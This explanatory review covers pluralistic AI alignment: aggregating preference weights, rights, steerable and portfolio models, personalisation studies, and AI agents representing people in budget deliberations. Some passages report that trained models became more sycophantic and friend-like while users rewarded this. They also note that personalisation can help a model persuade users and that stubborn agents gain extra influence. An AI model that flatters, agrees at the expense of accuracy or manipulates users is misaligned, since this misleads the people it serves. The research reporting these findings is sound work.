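If each person's weights sum to 1, one extra point on every objective counts as equally valuable to everyone. If everyone's vectors have equal length instead, an improvement of a fixed size in the direction each person most prefers counts as equally valuable. Neither scale is obviously fairer, and neither measures how strongly someone feels about transplant policy as a whole.

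The researchers used the average vector to train an allocation policy and tested it on historical data from 2019. It achieved 95 percent of the best score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for the current American policy. A simple rule that considers only life years achieved 92 percent, so the other five weights hardly affect that comparison. They make more difference to patients from disadvantaged communities, 66.2 percent of whom received a transplant under the trained policy, compared with 60.8 percent under the simple rule.

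The survey went to members of academic communities, although patients on the waiting list bear most of the consequences. The objectives came from discussions with clinical experts and from earlier research.

### Preferences that may not deserve their weight

Even with a perfect common scale, adding scores would take people's preferences as given. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is only as good as the reasons behind it. Expected utility theory can require preferences to be consistent, but it has no standard for which preferences are acceptable.

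People have some preferences because they lack information. Members of group A might give caution a weight of only 0.2 because they don't know that both painkillers contain the same drug, which makes an overdose easy. If they knew, they might choose (0.4, 0.6), and R2 would beat R1 by 7.4 to 6.0. A developer who uses the informed vector has to guess what people would want if they knew more. A correct guess serves them better, but the developer could mistake a real difference in values for ignorance.

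People also adapt their preferences to what they can get, as the philosopher Jon Elster discussed in *Sour Grapes* (1983). Someone whose language chatbots handle badly may learn to expect short, simple answers and report that detail doesn't matter to them. A model trained on the low weight they put on detail would keep giving them poor answers, and their reported satisfaction would seem to justify it.

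Other preferences are hostile. A user may enjoy answers that demean another group, and a plain sum counts that enjoyment as a benefit. Harsanyi wanted to exclude malice, envy and similar attitudes. Pitis handles them by weakening the third condition so that it applies only when everyone is indifferent. The weights can then be negative, so if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the overall ranking may be the opposite of the sociopath's. In practice, developers usually exclude hostile preferences by leaving them off the list of attributes. They are making a moral judgment about which preferences count before any user states a weight.

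### Rights and people without a vector

A weighted sum can also trade away things that many people regard as rights. Suppose a model could reveal a private person's home address to a million curious users. Each user would gain 0.01 points and the person would lose 10. The users' gains add up to 10,000 points, so the sum favours revealing the address. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of good results, not goods to add to the total. In the heart-transplant study, fair access is one of six objectives. With the average weights, an improvement of a tenth of the scale in life years offsets a fall of about four tenths in the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities.

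A developer can turn a right into a fixed limit, such as never revealing a private address. Fixed limits work less well for risks. Almost all medical answers have a tiny chance of harming someone, so an absolute right not to be harmed would forbid them. Once the limit depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, the developer is again weighing harms against benefits. Rights can also conflict, as when warning one person about a danger would violate another's privacy.

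The person whose address is at stake may never have used the model, so no preference vector represents them. The same is true of a child whose parent asks how much painkiller to give. If the parent belongs to group A, the score favours R1, though the child bears the risk. A developer can invent a vector for them, but must then decide without hearing from them what they would want and how much they count.

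### Agreed standards and fair claims

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems shouldn't try to satisfy combined preferences. They propose instead that each system follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the role negotiate and agree on those standards. A system that gives medical information might have to mention any dangerous interaction, even if the user doesn't want to hear about it, while one that helps write fiction would follow different rules. On this view, people with different values need to agree only on how each kind of system should behave, not on what is best overall.

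They also think that current training treats some of its data as the wrong kind of information. When raters judge whether a response is harmful, they apply a particular standard, which may not match what they would choose all things considered. Averaging that judgment with other people's likes and dislikes mixes two kinds of information. Some people may also not trade off their values at a fixed rate. Group A's vector implies that one point of helpfulness is worth exactly four points of caution, but a real member might refuse to put a number on that trade-off.

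Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling defend a related view in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that following users' intentions, or aiming to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and doesn't justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They want AI systems to follow principles produced by fair processes, which people with different beliefs about value could accept. Such a process can include claims from people who aren't users, such as the child or the person whose address is private, and a claim doesn't have to be expressed as a weight.

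Both proposals can rule out hostile preferences and protect rights more easily than a sum can. But people still have to resolve conflicts to agree on a standard. Everybody may agree that a medical assistant should be careful but disagree about the minimum caution score for its answers. Group A might want at least 4, which allows all three painkiller responses, while group B wants at least 6, which excludes R1.

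One way to settle it is to choose the response whose strongest objection is weakest, an idea common in contract-based ethics. If we measure a group's objection to a response by how far the response scores below that group's favourite, the strongest objection is 2.3 points for R1 (from group B), 2.2 for R2 (from group A) and 1.65 for R3 (from group B), so R3 wins. But this method still compares one group's losses with the other's, as a sum does. Doubling group A's vector changes the strongest objections to 2.3 for R1, 4.4 for R2 and 3.2 for R3, so R1 wins.

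Requiring unanimous agreement avoids that comparison, but the result then depends on the default, which is what the model does if the groups can't agree. Suppose the default is a refusal, which scores 0 for helpfulness and 10 for caution. Group A rates a refusal at 2.0 and group B rates it at 7.0, and R2 is the only one of the three responses that both groups prefer to it. If the default is instead a full answer without warnings, which scores 9 and 0, the groups rate it at 7.2 and 2.7, and R1 is the only response that both prefer to it. Whoever controls the default can therefore decide the outcome in advance, even if everyone has a veto.

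## Keeping several preference vectors instead of one

If a model gives R1 to group A and R2 to group B, the groups score their answers at 8.0 and 7.8. With equal shares, that averages 7.9, compared with 6.80 for the best single response given to both groups. Serving the groups separately also spares developers from deciding whether one group's gain outweighs the other's loss. They can do this with one model that adjusts to each user, a small set of models, or a separate model tuned to each individual.

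### One model that follows a profile

A model is steerable if it can adjust to any profile a user gives it. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a steerable system that chooses between existing responses. The profile is a list of target levels from 0 to 1, one per attribute. For each attribute, a language model reads a definition and five similar examples, writes out its reasoning, and then scores all the responses side by side. The system picks the response whose scores are closest to the targets by Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences).

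This rule can pick responses that no weighted sum would. Suppose a user wants level 6 on both helpfulness and caution in the painkiller example. R3 is 0.5 points from that target, R2 is 3.2 away and R1 is 3.6 away, so the rule picks R3, although no preference vector ranks it first. But the rule would also pick R3 over a response that scored 9 on both attributes, because that response is 4.2 points from the target. The rule therefore works poorly for attributes such as correctness, where more is better.

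Adams and colleagues tested the system on two datasets labelled by people. One had 500 prompts from HelpSteer2, each with two graded responses. The other had 336 morally contested questions from the Moral Integrity Corpus, with chatbot answers labelled on six values: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A choice counted as correct if the human labels also put that response closest to the target. The table compares the system with describing the profile in the prompt, using two Llama models. Guessing would be right about half the time.

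| Dataset and model size | Profile in the prompt | Scores and distance |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2, 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |
| Moral questions, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions, 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |

Language models and reward models that received no profile did about as well as guessing on average, because they favoured responses with high levels of every attribute. Prompting didn't fully overcome this tendency, so it worked poorly for profiles that specified low levels. The scoring method reduced the problem by having the model grade the responses and using a formula to choose among them. A developer can also store the grades and reuse them for any new profile.

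Even the best result was wrong almost a third of the time. The test profiles were random, so some included combinations that few people would want, such as a correct but incoherent answer. The profiles also had no importance weights, which Adams and colleagues leave to future work, so the system can't record that the patient in the earlier example minds the wrong level of jargon more than the doctor does.

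Steering may also serve some people better than others. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports that personalising improved alignment for all the value priorities it tested, but that alignment remained worse for some than for others. Its explanation is that a model's default behaviour isn't neutral, so it is harder to steer the model toward values that are far from that default.

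### A small set of models

A provider may prefer a few fixed models, which it can test thoroughly before anyone uses them. In the painkiller example, two models are enough, one that always gives R1 and one that always gives R2, because every preference vector ranks one of these responses first. With more attributes, it is harder to choose which models to keep. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* presents a three-step algorithm for this called PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs).

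First, PALM builds a grid of preference vectors, spacing the weights by a fixed percentage. Even spacing can distort small weights. With steps of 0.1, the nearest grid point to (0.95, 0.05) may be (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight. Percentage spacing would need infinitely many points near zero, so PALM stops making the steps smaller below a chosen minimum. In one test with two attributes, PALM set the larger weight to 1 and the smaller to 0, 0.20, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 or 1. Either attribute could have the larger weight, so the grid had 13 vectors, each rescaled to sum to 1.

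Second, PALM trains policies for only some of these vectors, in what the paper calls a lazy search. Suppose it has trained one policy for group A, which scores 8.0, and one for group B, which scores 7.8. The vector halfway between theirs is (0.55, 0.45). Any policy's score for that vector is the average of its scores for the two groups, so no policy can score above 7.9. Always giving R2 yields a score of 6.80, 86 percent of that limit. PALM therefore skips this vector if the developer accepts a loss of 15 percent, but it trains a policy for the vector if the developer accepts only 10 percent. PALM always trains next for the vector with the largest possible loss, and it stops when the possible loss is acceptable for every vector on the grid.

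Third, PALM removes redundant policies. It keeps the policy that serves the most vectors acceptably, then the one that serves the most of the remaining vectors, and so on until every vector has an acceptable policy.

The paper proves that for every preference vector, including those not on the grid, at least one remaining policy comes close to the best that training could have produced. The shortfall is at most a chosen percentage plus a fixed amount. This guarantee doesn't depend on how many people share a vector, so someone with rare priorities gets the same protection as someone with common ones. It does depend on the attribute scores being right.

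The upper bound on the number of policies needed rises as the developer's limit on acceptable loss gets stricter, and it grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If each user cares about only a few attributes, the bound grows much more slowly, as a power of the total number of attributes. In practice, far fewer policies were enough. On HelpSteer prompts with four attributes, the largest grid had 14,911 vectors, but PALM trained 11 or 12 policies and kept five.

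The next table shows the largest percentage loss for any of 50 test vectors, compared with training a separate policy for that vector.

| Policies kept | PALM | Evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.6% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

PALM's lead with two or three policies seems to come partly from a weak comparison. With four attributes and four or fewer policies, the paper's rule for even spacing yields only vectors that put all their weight on one attribute. With two policies, two of the four attributes would get no weight. PALM also trained 9 to 13 policies to find the best two, while the other method trained only two. On a safety task with two attributes, the methods had nearly equal losses with two policies, at 5.4 and 5.3 percent. The researchers didn't enforce all the conditions of their proof in these experiments, so the losses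 are measurements, not guaranteed limits.

Still, evenly spaced weights can produce a redundant model. In one example, models with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) were asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, and they gave almost the same answer, that it isn't. The model with PALM's third choice of weights, (0.70, 0.30), answered that people generally consider it wrong. Users who can't put numbers on their priorities could choose among the models by reading sample answers like these.

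### A model for each person

Full personalisation goes further and learns from each user's own feedback. Developers often test it on simulated users, but Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tried it on real ones. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated responses for PRISM two years earlier, and compared four kinds of model:

- a base model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with no further training
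- the same model after DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings pooled together
- a personalised model, trained on the same ratings but with a short learned code for each user
- a prompted model, which received either the user's demographic details or a written summary of their preferences

Each user's code is a weighted mix of components that all users share, much as in reward factorization. Participants talked to all four models side by side, without knowing which was which. They did this once on any topic, once about their values, once about something controversial and once about their emotional wellbeing.

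| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating compared with base (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Most of the improvement came from training on PRISM, with or without personalisation. Personalising raised the average rating by a statistically significant 1.46 points, but it didn't significantly change how often participants ranked the model first after the full conversation. Compared with the base model, participants said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the personalised model and 33 cents more for the pooled one. These results agree with the earlier analysis of PRISM, where the best personal information improved predictions by only 0.13 percentage points.

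Some of what participants rewarded may not be good for them. Both trained models wrote longer responses, and each extra 100 characters in the first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. The trained models were also more sycophantic (too quick to flatter and agree) and presented themselves more as friends. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with more of either trait, even after adjustment for length. The personalised model's lead over the base model remained significant after that adjustment, while the pooled model's lead shrank more, so personalising did more than lengthen the answers.

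The poor result for prompting may not apply to the best current models, because the study used small open models with simple prompts. Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models correctly overall, but picked the same favourite as the real person in only 32.3 percent of cases, where guessing would give 25 percent. This rose to 40.1 percent when the simulator saw the person's actual conversations. These low match rates are a reason for caution about CAPE and other methods tested mainly on simulated users.

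### Whether the small gain is an argument against personalising

Defenders of personalisation can blame PRISM's small amount of data on each person. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) treats sparse data as a problem that better design can solve, for example by choosing informative questions or adapting from a few examples. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 percent over models without personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks.

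That evidence doesn't show whether personalising beats a good pooled model trained on the same people, which is the main doubt. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may have done so well because people share many preferences, or because the topics they raise reveal what they want. If people who want blunt political answers also ask most of the political questions, a pooled model can learn to be blunt about politics without knowing who is asking. Out-of-date preferences seem a less likely explanation, because 92 percent of participants agreed that the statement they had written two years earlier still described what they wanted. To test the sparse-data argument fairly, researchers would need to collect many more ratings per person and compare the same two kinds of training.

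Gârbacea also argues that average satisfaction hides how badly a shared model serves minorities. An average gain of 1.46 points could come from large gains for a few people and almost none for most. The average would then understate the case for personalising, but a developer would need results for those few people to know whether this was happening.

### Who sets the limits

Under personalisation, the developer still chooses the list of attributes, and most defenders also want to limit what users may choose. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which sorts behaviour into three classes. Users may choose style, tone, length, format and level of expertise. Models may adapt on value-laden or sensitive topics only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties stay the same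 for everyone.

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Tone and length are often safe to adapt, but health information, emotional states and guesses about politics or religion require stronger consent and the option to delete them. Participants in PRISM-X rated the acceptability of methods that use preferences people deliberately give at 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychology.

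These limits are easiest to accept where disagreement matters least, but groups A and B disagree about caution in a medical answer, where warnings about dangerous drug combinations are safety-critical. If the developer requires a caution score of at least 5 for everyone, group A can no longer have R1. Its best remaining response is R3, so its score falls from 8.0 to 6.4, while group B keeps R2. If the minimum is 4, both groups keep their favourites. Even though each group has its own vector, the developer's choice of a single minimum still determines how much group A's vector counts.

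Gârbacea answers that legal systems also set common rules for people with different values, and that open deliberation and a right to challenge the limits can make those limits legitimate. Common limits also help with the worry that nobody could audit millions of models that behave differently, since an auditor can check each one against the same rules. Auditing is easier still with a small set of models, such as PALM's.

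Even within such limits, a user's own preferences sometimes shouldn't decide the answer, as when a parent asks about painkillers for a child. Gârbacea's claim that personalisation helps minorities without making the majority worse off holds only when the answer affects nobody except the user. Shared outputs have the same problem. Colleagues who rely on one meeting summary can each ask privately for a different tone, but they need the same record of what the group decided.

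### Being served what one already believes

A model that learns a user's opinions may start to repeat them. Gârbacea warns of filter bubbles, in which people mostly see views they already hold, and of value lock-in, in which a system satisfies people's current preferences so well that they have no reason to revise them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* acknowledges that knowing a user's opinions can also help a model persuade that user.

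Gârbacea replies that one model for everyone has the opposite fault. In a study she cites, heavy use of language models led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. She proposes requiring personalised models to present a range of views, and notes that many people would rather not hear only views like their own. Her proposal adds another attribute, diversity of views, and someone has to choose its minimum level.

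There is little direct evidence on the long-term effects of personalisation. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each participant a model that had access to earlier conversations, to the participant's answers to a long survey, or to no personal information. People's views of the model's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. But personalisation affected how they sought advice and shared information. A five-day study of relationship advice can't show whether years of personalised answers would narrow someone's political views.

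Research on persuasion is also mixed. Akbulut and colleagues describe one study in which tailoring political arguments to people had a small effect compared with changing the model or its rhetorical strategy, and another in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive. Benchmarks for personalisation may not measure such effects. Li and colleagues say that PrefDisco doesn't test for information bubbles or for models that favour agreement over accuracy, so a model could score higher while getting worse in both respects.

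### When everyone gets the same policy

Some decisions, such as the limits on personalisation or a public budget, can't differ from user to user. People can still influence the single answer by giving reasons as well as weights. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this on people's behalf.

The researchers first had agents write prose policies for governing large groups of AI agents. In 1,000 simulated discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity, and the invented people they represented were easily satisfied. General wording can hide a conflict, so the researchers switched to a task where one side's gain is another's loss. Each group had to divide 100 percent of a budget among four priorities, which produces a result in the same form as a preference vector. For AI and privacy, for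 instance, the priorities were consent for using personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

In the main experiment, 746 people in the United States tried three ways of reaching a budget. In the first, direct discussion, the participant debated with four agents playing other people, while another AI system drafted the budget. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant, read four simulated interviews and wrote the budget alone.

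Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the representative agents and 6.1 for the single system, so on this scale the agents closed a little over half of the gap between the single system and direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction, which matches a separate satisfaction questionnaire, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. People also changed their own budgets more when they took part themselves, by 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9, so sending an agent gives up some of the chance to reconsider.

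The study simulated the other members of each group, so it can't show whether people with opposing interests would accept the result. Participants also didn't compare these processes with averaging everybody's budgets, which would take fewer resources and give each person a known share.

Discussion doesn't give each person a known share of influence. In 5,947 further debates between agents representing simulated people, every agent could send one message per round, but some influenced the budget more than others. The researchers measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget was to the one its simulated person had wanted. Agents instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers had more influence, as did agents that spoke later. Of the five models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

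Participants may have a reason to exploit this. Those whose agents were less cooperative, and so pushed harder for their views, rated being represented more favorably relative to direct discussion than other participants did. If only some people know to make their agents stubborn, they gain weight that nobody assigned to them. The advantage may disappear if everyone does it, and the discussion may get worse. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use when it chooses. That would limit how often an agent speaks, but a person with a more persuasive model would still have more influence.
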